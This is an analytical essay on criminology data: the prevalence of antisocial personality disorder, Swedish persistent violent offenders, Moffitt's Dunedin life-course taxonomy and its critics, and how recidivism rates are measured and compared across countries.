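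A newer review gives more reason to think the American figure is too high. *The global epidemiology of personality disorder* (2025) excluded self-report questionnaires and estimated that 5.2% of people in rich countries have any personality disorder at about age 43. That total covers ten named disorders as well as unspecified ones, so ASPD alone is unlikely to account for 4.3 percentage points of it. Part of the gap must come from counting lifetime cases, and part from the way interviewers ask questions. Newer surveys can't yet explain the gap, because the review found no eligible data after 2014, according to The Mental Elf's summary for clinicians, *A global perspective on personality disorders*.

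### Growing out of it

Many people with ASPD calm down in middle age. Surveys have found the highest rates in people under about 35, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because a lifetime diagnosis should still count after someone reforms. If fewer 60-year-olds than 30-year-olds have one, either some older people with ASPD have died or forgotten their past behavior, or fewer people in the older generation ever had ASPD. Early death could explain part of the difference, since people with ASPD die younger than average.

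Studies that follow the same people over time are more convincing. Goldstein and Grant describe a pioneering one by the sociologist Lee Robins, who traced child guidance patients from the 1920s for 30 years. Of the 94 who became "sociopaths", in the language of the time, 12% had remitted and another 27% had improved, at a median age of 35. The psychiatrist Donald Black and his colleagues followed 71 men for 16 to 45 years after a hospital admission. They found that 27% had remitted and another 31% had improved, with improvement beginning at an average age of 40. Most people in both studies had not remitted, and about 61% in Robins's and 42% in Black's had not improved at all.

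Change can also reverse. In *Personality change in the Nottingham Study of Neurotic Disorder*, the share of patients with a sociopathic personality fell from 13.5% to 4.8% over 12 years, but was 9.0% after 30 years. The 30-year figure is based on only 89 of the original 200 patients, eight of whom had a sociopathic personality.

The three-year American follow-up has much larger numbers. More than half of the people with ASPD (52.2%) reported no antisocial act in that time. The last two columns below apply the follow-up rates to the lifetime rates from NESARC-III to estimate roughly how many adults are actively antisocial in any three-year period.

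| Reported over three years | People with ASPD | People with the adult pattern only | ASPD and active, share of all adults | Adult pattern and active, share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any antisocial act | 47.8% | 37.5% | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Major violation of others' rights | 21.2% | 12.4% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Violent act | 13.5% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Major violations include stealing, forging a signature, blackmail and injuring someone. On these figures, fewer than one adult in 100 has ASPD and has committed a major violation of somebody's rights in the past three years. The larger group without childhood trouble includes about twice as many people who were recently violent, though they make up a smaller share of their group.

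All of these numbers are probably too low, because people reported on themselves and anyone in prison at the time of the second interview dropped out of the sample, which removed some of the worst offenders. It is also uncertain whether the serious acts fade with age. After adjustment for other differences, people under 30 had four times the odds of reporting two or more antisocial acts compared with people over 65, but age did not independently predict violence or major violations. Goldstein and Grant think there may have been too few of these serious acts to detect an effect.

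### Arrest as a symptom

A survey that counts arrests as evidence of antisocial personality disorder will find the disorder among people who have been to jail. In *Neither mad nor bad?*, Schnittker, Larimore and Lee (2020) tested how much this matters, using the National Comorbidity Survey, in which 5,001 Americans gave interviews in the early 1990s and again about ten years later. The second interview used one or two true-or-false statements to assess each adult sign of the disorder. People counted as having the lawbreaking sign if they had ever been arrested or had "done things that could get a person arrested".

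Schnittker and colleagues counted everyone with three of the seven signs, then removed the lawbreaking sign and counted again, still requiring three:

| Contact with the law | All seven signs | Without lawbreaking | Share of cases left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offended, never arrested | 26% | 8% | 31% |
| Arrested, never jailed | 24% | 7% | 29% |
| Jailed for less than 30 days | 36% | 13% | 36% |
| Jailed for 30 days or more | 46% | 19% | 41% |
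| All adults | 14% | 5% | 36% |

About a third of all cases still qualified under the stricter rule, as did about two fifths of cases among people who had served 30 days or more. Among adults who reported no offense, fewer than 1% qualified under either rule.

Circularity does not explain the whole drop. Everyone who has been arrested automatically has the lawbreaking sign, so they need two of the other six signs under the standard rule and three under the revised rule. The revision therefore removes a suspect item but also makes the diagnosis harder for them to meet. If Schnittker and colleagues had lowered the requirement to two of six, the rates for people who had offended would not have changed. The exercise does show how little the standard rule requires besides an arrest. Someone who has been arrested and has the irresponsibility sign needs only one more. Irresponsibility was the most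 common sign, found in 63% of adults, because it was enough to agree that they sometimes fail to do what they promise.

The survey also ignored childhood behavior, so its 14% should be compared with NESARC-III's 24.6%, not with the 4.3% for the full diagnosis. Removing one item from the criteria would probably affect the full diagnosis less, because people with ASPD tend to have more symptoms. In Goldstein and Grant's sample, they had shown an average of 9.7 antisocial symptoms since age 15, compared with 6.6 for people with only the adult pattern. Nobody has reported that calculation for the full diagnosis, however. NESARC interviewers also asked about particular acts, such as vandalism and starting fights, so their results probably depend less on whether the police got involved.

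Police scrutinize some people much more than others. Schnittker and colleagues cite figures showing that about 30% of Americans, and 49% of Black men, have been arrested by age 23. Some arrests never lead to a charge, and many are for drug possession, which does not necessarily injure anyone else. Ehlers and colleagues compared antisocial histories among Black, white and American Indian participants in two family studies. The problems appeared in much the same order in all three groups, but schools suspended or expelled Black and American Indian participants more often, and police arrested them more often and at younger ages. Jail can also add symptoms, because employers and landlords turn former prisoners away, and unsteady work and unpaid debts then count as irresponsibility.

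Counting arrests also makes the disorder look more permanent than it is, because an arrest at 20 still counts at 60. Of the 355 people who met the criteria in the first interview, 45% met them again ten years later with the lawbreaking sign included, but only 18% without it. Some people stopped meeting the criteria because the researchers used a different edition in the second interview.

Lack of remorse was rare in every group. Only 5% of adults denied that they usually feel bad when they hurt or upset someone. The figure was about 4% among people who had committed no offense, 3% among those who had served short terms and no more than 10% among those who had served longer ones. Former prisoners may have learned to express remorse, and callous people can lie when asked about it. Among the few people who qualified for the diagnosis without any offense, 87% admitted to lying or conning people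 to get what they wanted, compared with 36% of the diagnosed people who had served 30 days or more. Because they had no arrests to count toward the diagnosis, they needed three other signs, and deceit was nearly always one of them. The survey probably included no more than two dozen such people, too few to say much about.

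## Persistent offenders in Sweden and in the Dunedin cohort

Arrest records distort a psychiatric diagnosis when they count as a symptom, but they have the great advantage of including people without their consent. A country with good court records can count everyone with a conviction, including people who would refuse an interview. Sweden has some of the best such records. They contain little information about what offenders were like as small children, but researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, began following about a thousand three-year-olds in the 1970s and are still following them.

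### Violent convictions in a whole country

Every Swedish resident has a personal identification number, which lets researchers link court records to school and hospital records. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2014), in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions*, did this for all 2,393,765 people who were born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980 and lived there at age 15. They counted convictions for violence from 1973 to the end of 2004, when the oldest people were 46 and the youngest 24. Violence included homicide, robbery, assault, threats and arson, but not sexual offenses. Swedish conviction records suit such a count because the law allows neither plea bargains, which could reduce an assault charge to a milder offense, nor an insanity defense, which could keep severely mentally ill offenders out of the records.

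In all, 93,642 people (3.9%) had at least one violent conviction. Falk and colleagues defined persistent violent offenders as those with three or more. These 24,342 people made up 1.0% of the population and had 63.2% of the 234,383 violent convictions. The 2,812 people with 11 or more convictions, about 0.1% of the population, had 19.8%. The median violent offender had one conviction, and the maximum was 80.

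| Violent convictions reached | People | Share of population | Their share of all violent convictions | Share who got another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93,642 | 3.9% | 100% | 44% |
| 2 | 41,257 | 1.7% | 78% | 59% |
| 3 | 24,342 | 1.0% | 63% | 68% |
| 4 | 16,435 | 0.7% | 53% | 71% |
| 7 | 6,755 | 0.3% | 34% | 80% |
| 11 | 2,812 | 0.1% | 20% | 83% |

Luck alone would leave a few people with several convictions. The average was λ = 0.098 violent convictions per person, and if they had fallen on people at random, the share with three or more would have been

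$$P(N\ge 3)=1-e^{-\lambda}\left(1+\lambda+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)\approx 0.015\%,$$

or about 350 people. The real number was 70 times as high, so violent convictions do cluster in certain people.

The 1% figure depends partly on the choice of threshold, however. Falk and colleagues looked at the distribution first, then set the threshold so that the people who met it had more than half of the convictions. They could have set it at two convictions and reported that 1.7% of the population had 78% of the convictions.

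The population average also hides a large difference between the sexes. Women were 11% of all violent offenders and only 2% of those with 11 or more convictions. If half the population was male, about one man in 50 was a persistent violent offender, compared with fewer than one woman in 800.

The people convicted of violence most often had even more convictions for other crimes. Those with 11 or more violent convictions averaged 16.5 violent convictions and 50.7 convictions for other crimes, such as theft, drug offenses and dangerous driving.

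The registers don't show that this 1% are the same people as the roughly 1% of adults who count as psychopathic on the stricter tests. About 10% of the persistent offenders had ever received a hospital diagnosis of any personality disorder, while 35% had received one of alcohol or drug abuse. Both figures are underestimates, because the hospital register covers only inpatients. Still, some of these people were probably violent mainly when drunk and regretted it afterwards, which is a different failure from not caring about the harm.

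Convictions may be concentrated in fewer people than violence is, although Falk and colleagues assume that recorded and unrecorded crime are distributed across people in roughly the same way. The police look first at people they already know, so a man with five convictions is probably more likely to be convicted for the same punch than a man with none.

### Why each conviction makes another more likely

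Of the people with one violent conviction, 44% got a second. Of those with two, 59% got a third, and of those with three, 68% got a fourth. The share keeps rising more slowly after that. (Falk and colleagues write that it reaches about 90% after 11 convictions, but their own counts give 83%.)

One reading of these steps is that offending leads to more offending. Sampson and Laub (2005), in *A Life-Course View of the Development of Crime*, call this "cumulative disadvantage". For example, a young man who has been to prison is harder to employ, and without a job he has less to lose from committing another crime. On this account, the first-time offenders could all have started out alike, and their convictions made some of them more likely to offend again.

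The other reading is that nobody changes at all, and each step merely selects people who were more inclined to violence from the start. Suppose that 70% of first-time offenders have a 30% chance of another conviction after each one they get, and the other 30% have an 80% chance. After the first conviction, the share who get another is

$$0.7\times 0.3+0.3\times 0.8=45\%.$$

Most of the low-risk people drop out at that point, so the high-risk people, who were 30% of the original group, make up 53% of those with two convictions. Of those with two, 57% get a third, and of those with three, 68% get a fourth. These figures nearly match the Swedish ones, even though each person's chance of reconviction in the example never changes.

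The Swedish counts therefore don't show which of the two readings is right. The ages in the registers seem to support selection, since 60% of people with 11 or more convictions got their first before turning 19, compared with 27% of those with only one or two. But people first convicted young also had more years in which to be convicted again, and in which their convictions could ruin their prospects.

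Studies that follow the same person through changing circumstances are more informative. Sampson and Laub found that the same man commits less crime while he is married than while he is not, and they found similar effects for steady work and military service. Stable differences between men can't explain that, so circumstances matter at least somewhat. If they matter a lot, some of the 1% are people whose upbringing failed only slightly and whose later circumstances led them to keep offending.

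### The children of violent parents

In the Swedish registers, 4,610 of the persistent offenders (18.9%) had a parent with a conviction for violence. The figure was 11.6% among people with one or two violent convictions and 3.4% among people with none.

These percentages start from the offender and look back at the parent. To find a child's risk, the calculation has to run the other way. Out of 100,000 people in this population, about 1,017 are persistent violent offenders, and 193 of them have a parent with a violent conviction. Another 2,895 people have one or two violent convictions, and 336 of those have such a parent. Among the remaining 96,088 people, about 3,267 do. The risk for a child with a violently convicted parent is then

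$$\frac{193}{193+336+3{,}267}\approx 5\%.$$

For everyone else, the same arithmetic gives 824 persistent offenders among about 96,200 people, or 0.9%.

People with a parent convicted of a violent crime were therefore about six times as likely as others to become persistent violent offenders. Yet 95% of people with such a parent did not, and about four in five persistent offenders had no such parent. Fewer than four people in 100 have one, so even a large increase in their risk accounts for only a minority of persistent offenders.

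The calculation is approximate because Falk and colleagues did not look up the parents of every non-offender. They matched each violent offender with ten non-offenders by sex, month of birth and having a sibling, and the 3.4% comes from these non-offenders. This group was 89% male, but the parents of sons and daughters are probably much alike in this respect, so the error should be small.

A parent's violent conviction is also a crude sign of a bad home, because many violent parents are never convicted. About 60% of the persistent offenders had a parent convicted of a non-violent crime, but so did 31% of the non-offenders. The registers don't separate the effects of genes, a parent's example and a poor neighborhood, which would require studies of twins and adopted children. Among people who already had a violent conviction, having a parent convicted of violence raised the odds of persistence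 by a factor of only 1.3 once Falk and colleagues accounted for the offender's own history.

### Two kinds of young offender

Swedish court records begin at 15, the age of criminal responsibility, and by then some children have been in trouble for a decade. According to *The Dunedin study after half a century*, researchers in New Zealand invited 1,139 families who had a baby in Dunedin between April 1972 and March 1973 and still lived nearby three years later. They enrolled 1,037 of the children and have tested and interviewed them every few years since. At 45, 94% of those still alive took part. In May 2026, the Dunedin Study (2026) announced the end of its age-52 round with more than 92% still participating, an unusually high rate for a study this long. The published results on offending go up to age 45.

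The psychologist Terrie Moffitt used this cohort to work on the old puzzle of why most antisocial children don't become antisocial adults, even though nearly all antisocial adults were antisocial children. Crime also surges in the teens. Moffitt (1993), in *Adolescence-Limited and Life-Course-Persistent Antisocial Behavior*, estimates that the share of people who are antisocial temporarily increases almost tenfold. She argued that crime surges because many ordinary teenagers join a few difficult children in committing it for a few years, not because those few children commit far more of it.

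In her theory, offending has different causes in the two groups. A "life-course-persistent" offender starts out with subtle neurological problems that make him irritable, restless or slow to talk. His parents, who are often poor or troubled themselves, react harshly or inconsistently. Other children avoid him, he falls behind at school, and he keeps missing chances to learn how to get on with people. By adulthood, he has few honest ways to make a living and is in the habit of taking what he wants.

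An "adolescence-limited" offender has a fairly normal childhood. At 15, he has an adult body but few adult rights, and he copies the delinquents in his class because they seem to have the independence he wants. A few years later, he can gain real independence through a job and a partner, because he learned to work and to get on with people before he started breaking the law. Value transmission has mostly succeeded in him, since he knows and largely shares the rules even though he breaks them for a while.

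Moffitt and her colleagues first used simple criteria to identify the groups. They classified a boy as life-course-persistent if he had extreme behavior problems both at home and at school across the ages of 5 to 11, and reported many antisocial acts at 15 and 18. Fewer than 10% of boys qualified. About a quarter counted as adolescence-limited, meaning they got into a similar amount of trouble in their teens but lacked the long childhood history.

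Later, Odgers, Moffitt and colleagues, in *Female and male antisocial trajectories*, let a statistical model do the sorting. They scored each person at eight ages from 7 to 26 on whether he or she had engaged in six kinds of behavior in the past year: fighting, bullying, destroying property, lying, stealing and truancy. The model then grouped people whose scores followed similar paths. Moffitt (2023), in *History of an idea 1983-2023*, gives the sizes for both sexes together:

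| Group | Share of the cohort |
|---|---|
| Life-course-persistent | 10.5% |
| Adolescent-onset | 19.6% |
| Childhood-limited | 24.3% |
| Low | 45.6% |

These scores measure much milder behavior than violent convictions do. Lying included giving a false age, and stealing at older ages included leaving a rented home without paying the bills. The scores also don't show the well-known teenage surge in antisocial behavior. The average boy scored 1.9 out of 6 at age 7 and 1.7 at 18, because the researchers adapted the questions to each age and counted kinds of misbehavior regardless of seriousness. A 7-year-old who hits a classmate and an 18-year-old who joins a gang fight each get one point. The life-course-persistent group is therefore the tenth of the cohort who repeatedly behaved badly for their age, and they may or may not have committed serious crimes.

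### Childhoods and recoveries

Moffitt (2018), *Male antisocial behaviour in adolescence and beyond*, reports that persistent and adolescence-limited offenders had indistinguishable levels of antisocial behavior by age 15, although the persistent group reported more violence and had more convictions for it. Their childhoods had been very different. The persistent boys had scored worse than average on measures of parenting, temperament and mental ability. They also scored as hostile, suspicious and callous on personality tests. The adolescence-limited boys were close to average on nearly everything except how many delinquent friends they had, though they had an unusual taste for excitement.

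Carlisi, Moffitt and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between life-course-persistent antisocial behaviour and brain structure*, report an average childhood IQ of 93 in the persistent group, 101 in the adolescence-limited group and 104 in the low group. The persistent group also did clearly worse on a measure of brain health at age 3. Children that young have no criminal record, so convictions can't have caused this difference. It supports the view that courts partly select people who were already at risk.

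Moffitt also cites a Pittsburgh study in which persistent offenders and their parents had communicated badly from the earliest years. In the families of adolescence-limited offenders, communication was healthy until the teenager began offending, then got worse. A researcher who first met both kinds of family when the child was 16 might have blamed the parents in each case.

Children in the childhood-limited group misbehaved a lot when they were young and then mostly stopped. They fit poorly into the original theory, which had only two types of offender. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour* points out that Moffitt's own early work had found a "recovery" group as large as the persistent one. In the later model, this group was more than twice as large as the persistent one. About 70% of the children who began badly did not continue, so bad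 behavior at seven is a poor basis for deciding that a child's upbringing has failed.

Moffitt doubts that these children really recovered. A third of the childhood-limited group had a conviction as adults, and many were poor, lonely or anxious. In Britain, however, *Mid-life outcomes of young people's antisocial behavior* examined people born in 1970 when they were 46 and found no strong link between childhood-limited misbehavior and bad outcomes in midlife. Another of its findings counts against the idea that teenage offenders simply grow out of it. People whose trouble began in adolescence had a higher risk of many bad outcomes, including arrest, as did the early and persistent group.

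The Dunedin cohort shows a similar pattern. Between the ages of 26 and 38, 55% of the life-course-persistent men were convicted, compared with 30% of the adolescence-limited men and 18% of all men in the cohort. One in four of the persistent men spent time in prison, against one in 20 of the adolescence-limited men. But the persistent group was smaller. If it made up 10% of men and the adolescence-limited group 25%, then out of every 100 men, five or six persistent offenders were convicted in those 12 years, along with seven or eight men whose offending was supposed to be temporary.

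Moffitt accepts that recovery has come later than she predicted. She attributes this partly to people finishing their education, marrying and settling into a job at older ages than they did when she wrote the theory. She also thinks that "snares", such as addiction or a criminal record, can keep teenagers offending when they would otherwise have stopped. In an Australian study of more than 3,000 people, those who started offending in adolescence and carried on had run into more snares than those who stopped. This is evidence that offending leads to more offending, at least in people who started out fairly normal.

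Carlisi and colleagues scanned the brains of 672 cohort members at age 45 and compared the groups across 360 regions. The persistent group had a smaller surface area than the low group in 282 regions, while the adolescence-limited group showed no such difference in any. This fits the theory that only persistent offenders have a neurological problem, but the cohort had no earlier scans, so decades of drinking, poverty and poor health might have produced some of the difference. The persistent group's bodies also aged 4.3 years more than the low group's between 25 and 45, according to an abstract in the Dunedin Study's *Publications* list.

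### Whether anyone offends for life

By then, the persistent offenders were also committing less crime. Sampson and Laub think the label "life-course-persistent" is misleading for this reason, and they have the longest records to draw on. In 1940, Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck of Harvard Law School began a study of 500 delinquent boys from Boston. Sampson and Laub later traced the men to age 70 through police and death records, and interviewed 52 of them. Together, the 500 men had committed about 10,000 offenses. If lifelong offenders are at all common, this group should include some.

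Sampson and Laub combined 13 measures from before age 17, including IQ, temper tantrums and age at first arrest, and compared the 20% of boys at highest risk with the rest. The high-risk boys committed more crime, but in both groups offending rose steeply in the teens and then declined over many years. The age at last offense did not differ significantly between the groups. Sampson and Laub also looked at the 4% of boys (about 20) who were high-risk and came from the most damaging families. These boys stopped like the others and in later life offended slightly less. Sampson and Laub conclude that "life-course desistance is the more accurate label". *Life-Course Desisters?*, an earlier report on the same men, found no group whose offending stayed level as they aged.

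According to Sampson and Laub, Moffitt replied that she had never predicted a constant rate of crime, and that "persistent" meant these people would keep offending more than others their age. Sampson and Laub say they do not dispute a rate that is high but falling. They add that criminologists already called such people "chronic offenders", and they wonder what the new label contributes.

She also objected that they had looked at crimes and ignored the petty bad behavior that continues after a man gives up burglary. They checked this against more than 3,000 arrests for minor matters such as disorderly conduct, gambling and failing to support a family, and found that these also declined with age. That answers only part of the objection, because a man who bullies his wife and cheats his friends may never be arrested for it.

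Her remaining complaint was that the sample consisted entirely of delinquents. Sampson and Laub agree that this prevents them from testing the adolescence-limited half of her theory, but they think such a sample is ideal for finding persistent offenders. The complaint is a stronger objection to their claim that childhood measures can't predict who will persist. They were comparing very difficult boys with other seriously delinquent boys, and a measure that separates both groups from ordinary children may not separate them from each other. Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2016) studied the whole Dunedin cohort in *Childhood forecasting of a small segment of the population* and found that childhood risks, including poor brain health at three, strongly predicted who would later cost society the most.

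Sampson and Laub are mostly right on the main point, and lifelong offending at a steady rate looks very rare even among the boys most likely to show it. Later studies have found some exceptions. Moffitt's 2018 review mentions a small group of London men who were still being convicted at 56 and a few Dutch offenders who were still being convicted in their seventies. She also warns that prison, illness and early death take the worst offenders out of the crime statistics, so some men who seem to have reformed are in prison, disabled or dead. Sampson and Laub say that their result holds after they allow for time in prison.

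Skarðhamar (2009), in *Reconsidering the theory on adolescent-limited and life-course persistent antisocial behaviour*, questions whether the two types of offender should be taken literally. A trajectory model will sort people into groups even if they differ only by degree, and the number of groups depends on the data. Such models found four groups in Dunedin and five among the Boston men. The safer conclusion is that early, severe and wide-ranging problems tend to last longer, with no natural line between people who persist and people who stop.

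Stopping doesn't show that a person's values have changed, either. Sampson and Laub think marriage, the army and a steady job reduce crime in several ways. These institutions cut a man off from his old life and may give him a new idea of who he is, but they also put him under supervision and fill his evenings. Some of the men who stopped may therefore have been better supervised without caring any more about other people.

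### How concentrated the harm is

Moffitt's review reports that more than 90% of males aged 15 to 19 admit to breaking the law when researchers ask in confidence. The Dunedin Study lists a 2016 analysis in which men first convicted as adults made up 14% of all men and 32% of convicted men, which implies that about 44% of the men in the cohort had a conviction by age 38. If a single conviction counted as a failure of socialization, socialization would have failed for nearly half of these men, even though they grew up in a peaceful city in a rich country.

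Persistent bad behavior is much less common. About 10% of the Dunedin cohort showed it on a broad measure, and 1% of people in Sweden had repeated violent convictions. These small groups also commit a large share of crime. Moffitt estimates that the life-course-persistent group commits about half of all crime. If that group is 10.5% of the population, its average member commits between eight and nine times as much crime as the average person outside it. Caspi and colleagues found that about a fifth of the Dunedin cohort accounted for 81% of its criminal convictions.

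The Swedish figure of 63% is partly circular because Falk and colleagues picked out the people with the most convictions, who were bound to have a disproportionate share of them. Even so, convictions were more concentrated than chance alone would produce. Moffitt's estimate is lower, but it avoids the circularity because the Dunedin researchers formed their groups from reports of behavior, not court records.

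It is easy to overestimate how much violence a society could prevent by dealing with its persistent offenders. Falk and colleagues write that stopping every violent career after the third conviction would prevent 53% of all violent convictions. But 53% is the share belonging to people with four or more, and it includes the first three convictions of each of those people, which would already have happened. There were 16,435 such people with 124,447 convictions, so the number prevented would be

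$$124{,}447-3\times 16{,}435=75{,}142,$$

or 32% of the total. Of the other 68%, rather more than half belongs to people who never got a third violent conviction. The rest consists of the first three convictions of the persistent offenders, from the years before anyone could have identified them by their records.

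## Reoffending after prison

American police arrest about seven in ten prisoners within five years of their release. Everyone in this group had already gone to prison at least once, so recidivism rates measure how well correction works on people whose upbringing, or later life, has already gone wrong, rather than how often upbringing fails.

A country that uses prison sparingly may well have a high return rate, because the people it does lock up are the most likely to offend again. Suppose one society sends 5% of its people to prison at some point and 60% of those go back, while another sends only its worst 1% and 80% go back. The second society's prisons look less successful, but only 0.8% of its population returns to prison, compared with 3% in the first.

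### Arrest, conviction and return to prison

The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 34 States in 2012* (2021) reports that 62% of released prisoners were arrested within three years and 71% within five. Within five years, 46% had returned to prison, so at least a quarter were arrested but did not return to prison in that time.

The Bureau followed an earlier group, released in 24 states in 2008, for ten years. Police arrested 66% of them within three years and 82% within ten, and 61% returned to prison within the ten years for a new sentence or for violating parole or probation. The share arrested in a given year fell from 43% in the first year to 22% in the tenth.

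About 50% of people released from prison in 2005 went back within three years, compared with 39% of those released in 2012, according to the Council on Criminal Justice, an American think tank. Arrest rates stayed high, so part of the fall probably came from courts and parole officers sending fewer people back, rather than from changes in how people behaved.

In England and Wales, the Ministry of Justice's *Quality statement proven reoffending statistics* defines a proven reoffense as an offense committed within a year that leads to a conviction, caution, reprimand or warning within that year or the following six months. The ministry's *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026) covers about 87,000 people who left prison or received a caution or a non-custodial sentence in those months. Of these, 29.9% reoffended, committing an average of 5.1 offenses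 each. Among adults who left prison, the rate was 40.6%.

A quarter earlier, the rate for adults leaving prison had been 44.0%. The Ministry attributes the fall to a change in who got out, mainly because a new policy let some prisoners leave after 40% of their sentence instead of half. This brought more people with longer sentences into the group, and they reoffend much less. The rate was 68.2% after sentences of under 12 months and 22.9% after longer ones. If *s* is the share of the group with short sentences, then

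$$68.2s+22.9(1-s)=40.6,$$

which gives *s* ≈ 39%. With the same two rates, a share of 47% would have produced the earlier figure of 44.0%. A modest change in the mix could thus account for the whole improvement, even if nobody behaved any better.

Measured reoffending rates also depend on how quickly the courts work, because the statistics leave out an offense if the courts take too long over it. In the Ministry of Justice's *Justice in numbers* (2026), the reoffending rate for all offenders falls from 28.1% in late 2018 to 23.1% in late 2020, then rises to 29.9%. The Ministry links the dip to the pandemic. Some of the dip may have been real, because people stuck at home have fewer chances to steal or fight, but court delays may also have contributed.

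Return to prison is the hardest measure to interpret. Many prisoners in England and Wales serve the last part of their sentence outside, under supervision, and can be recalled for breaking its conditions. Prisoners' Advice Service's *Three of every four prisoners released are recalled back to prison* (2025) reports 13,296 releases and 10,101 recalls in the first three months of 2025. These numbers don't support the title, because many of the people recalled in those months had left prison earlier. The Howard League's *More people were recalled to prison than released* (2026) gives 12,338 recalls and 12,278 releases for April to June 2026, so the same calculation would produce a recall rate above 100%. Only 23% of the recall decisions in early 2025 involved a charge of further offending. Far more involved failures such as losing touch with a probation officer or not living at an approved address.

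### Why country rankings mislead

Norway is famous for humane prisons and a reoffending rate of about 20%, but that rate depends on how reoffending is measured. In *Pick a number. Mapping recidivism measures and their consequences*, Andersen and Skardhamar calculated rates from 9% to 53% using only Norwegian records. They varied the starting group (people charged, people convicted or people leaving prison), the event that counted as a relapse (a new charge, conviction or prison sentence) and the length of the follow-up.

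A more recent Norwegian pilot project had similar problems. Mohn and Crowo (2026), in *Tilbakefall etter ilagt straffereaksjon* ("Relapse after a criminal sanction"), followed 59,464 people whom Norwegian courts or prosecutors had punished in 2019. Of those whose only punishment was an immediate prison term, 24% committed another offense within a year and were punished for it. The figure is 21% if the new punishment has to be registered within two years of the first, and 14% if only more serious offenses count, mostly those with a maximum sentence above one year. The year is counted from the sentence, not from release, so some of these people spent part of it in prison.

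Mohn and Crowo also found that 30% of the punished people who lived in Norway reoffended within three years, compared with 10% of those who didn't. Many in the second group presumably left the country, and Norwegian records would not include any crimes they committed elsewhere.

Other countries define reoffending differently. The Irish Central Statistics Office's *Prison re-offending statistics 2022* (2025) counts convictions within three years, and Statistics Denmark counts them within two.

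| Starting group | What counts | Follow-up | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, released 2012 | Arrest | 3 years | 62% |
| United States, released 2012 | Return to prison | 3 years | 39% |
| Ireland, released 2019 | Conviction | 3 years | 57% |
| Denmark, released 2021 | Conviction | 2 years | 55% |
| England and Wales, adults released July to September 2024 | Conviction or caution | 1 year | 40.6% |
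| Norway, sentenced to prison only, 2019 | Offense leading to a new punishment | 1 year from sentence | 24% |

No two countries in the table measure the same thing. The psychiatrist Seena Fazel and his colleagues have repeatedly collected such figures from around the world and warned against ranking them. In *A systematic review of criminal recidivism rates worldwide* (2019), Yukhnenko, Sridhar and Fazel found two-year reconviction rates from 20% to 63%, but concluded that the rates were not comparable between countries even though the follow-up was the same length.

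Even with a shared definition, return rates would depend on whom each country imprisons. Norwegians punished for drunk driving reoffended much less than those punished for drug offenses, so a country that jails many drunk drivers will have a lower return rate than one that fines them. Science Norway's *The number of sex offenders serving time in Norwegian prisons has doubled* reports that half of people convicted of theft receive another sentence within five years, compared with 36% of drug offenders and 11% of sex offenders. Only 4% of sex offenders are punished for a new sexual offense, but victims often don't report sexual crimes, so the true rate must be higher.

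### Counting the same people again

Even a perfectly measured return rate can overstate the share of prisoners who return. *Following Incarceration, Most Released Offenders Never Return to Prison* (Rhodes, Gaes, Luallen and colleagues, 2016) explains why. Researchers usually start with everyone released in a particular year. Someone who returns to prison repeatedly is also released repeatedly, and so has many more chances to be in the sample than someone who goes once.

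If 90 of 100 people who go to prison get out once and never return, and the other ten get out five times each, there would be 90 + 50 = 140 releases. The ten would return after each of their first four releases, so 40 of the 140 releases, or 29%, would end in a return, even though only 10% of the people ever return. The ten would also account for 50 of the 140 releases, so they would make up about 36% of a typical release cohort.

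If the average person in such a group gets out *m* times over a lifetime, every release except the last ends in a return, so the share of releases that do is

$$r=\frac{m-1}{m}=1-\frac{1}{m}.$$

In the example, *m* is 1.4 and *r* is 29%. Because *r* depends only on the average, it doesn't show how the returns are spread across people. When people average two releases each, *r* is 50%. All 100 people might go to prison exactly twice, in which case everyone returns, or 90 might go once and ten might go 11 times, in which case only a tenth return.

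Using about a dozen years of American prison records, Rhodes and colleagues estimated that roughly two in three people who go to prison never return. Their estimate is consistent with 61% of the 2008 release group returning within ten years, because that group included a disproportionate number of people who had already been in and out of prison repeatedly. A dozen years is too short to capture every return, so the true share who never return is probably a little lower.

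The correction also affects the first example in this section. To find the share of the population that returns to prison, we can multiply 5% by 60% only if 60% of imprisoned *people* return. If the 60% came from a release cohort, the resulting 3% is too high. If one person in three returns, the share is about 1.7%.

Release cohorts are a poor basis for claims about how many people are beyond correction, but they are still the right basis for some decisions. For example, a probation service that has to supervise everyone released this year needs to know how many of those people will reoffend, including those it has supervised several times before.

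### Whether prison changes later conduct

In the English figures, people who serve long sentences reoffend a third as often as people who serve short ones, but the Ministry of Justice warns against concluding that long sentences work. Courts give short sentences to many persistent thieves and long ones to many people who have committed a single grave crime, and the two groups would probably reoffend at different rates whatever the sentence. People are also older after a long sentence, and older people reoffend less. In Ireland, 78% of young adults reoffended within three years of release, compared with 32% of those aged 51 and over. Rising reconviction rates in Sweden were similarly hard to interpret, because either punishment or the selection of offenders could have produced them.

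Some courts have accidentally provided a better test by assigning cases to judges at random. Over many cases, a strict judge and a lenient one then see similar defendants, so a difference in what the defendants do later must come from what the judges did. Say the strict judge imprisons 50% of defendants and the lenient one 30%, and that 40% of the strict judge's defendants reoffend compared with 44% of the lenient judge's. If the judges differ only in how often they choose prison, its effect is

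$$\frac{40-44}{0.50-0.30}=-20\text{ percentage points}.$$

The four-point gap has to be scaled up because the choice of judge changed the sentence for only one defendant in five. The result applies only to those defendants. It doesn't cover murderers, whom both judges would imprison, or first-time shoplifters, whom neither would.

*Incarceration, Recidivism, and Employment* (Bhuller, Dahl, Løken and colleagues, 2020) used this method in Norway. Prison cut the chance of reoffending within five years by somewhat less than 30 percentage points, and the effect continued after release. The reduction came from people who had not been working before prison. Many of them took part in job training there, and their employment rose afterwards. People who already had jobs did not benefit in the same way, and often lost those jobs because they were imprisoned.

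A similar study in Houston, *The Criminal and Labor Market Impacts of Incarceration* (Mueller-Smith, 2015), found instead that prison and jail made people more likely to commit crimes after release and less likely to work. Neither result generalizes to all prisons. *The Impact of Incarceration on Recidivism* (Loeffler and Nagin, 2022) reviewed this kind of research and found that most studies of imprisonment after conviction showed little effect on reoffending. Most of the studies that found a benefit came from places that emphasize rehabilitation, unlike most of those that found harm.

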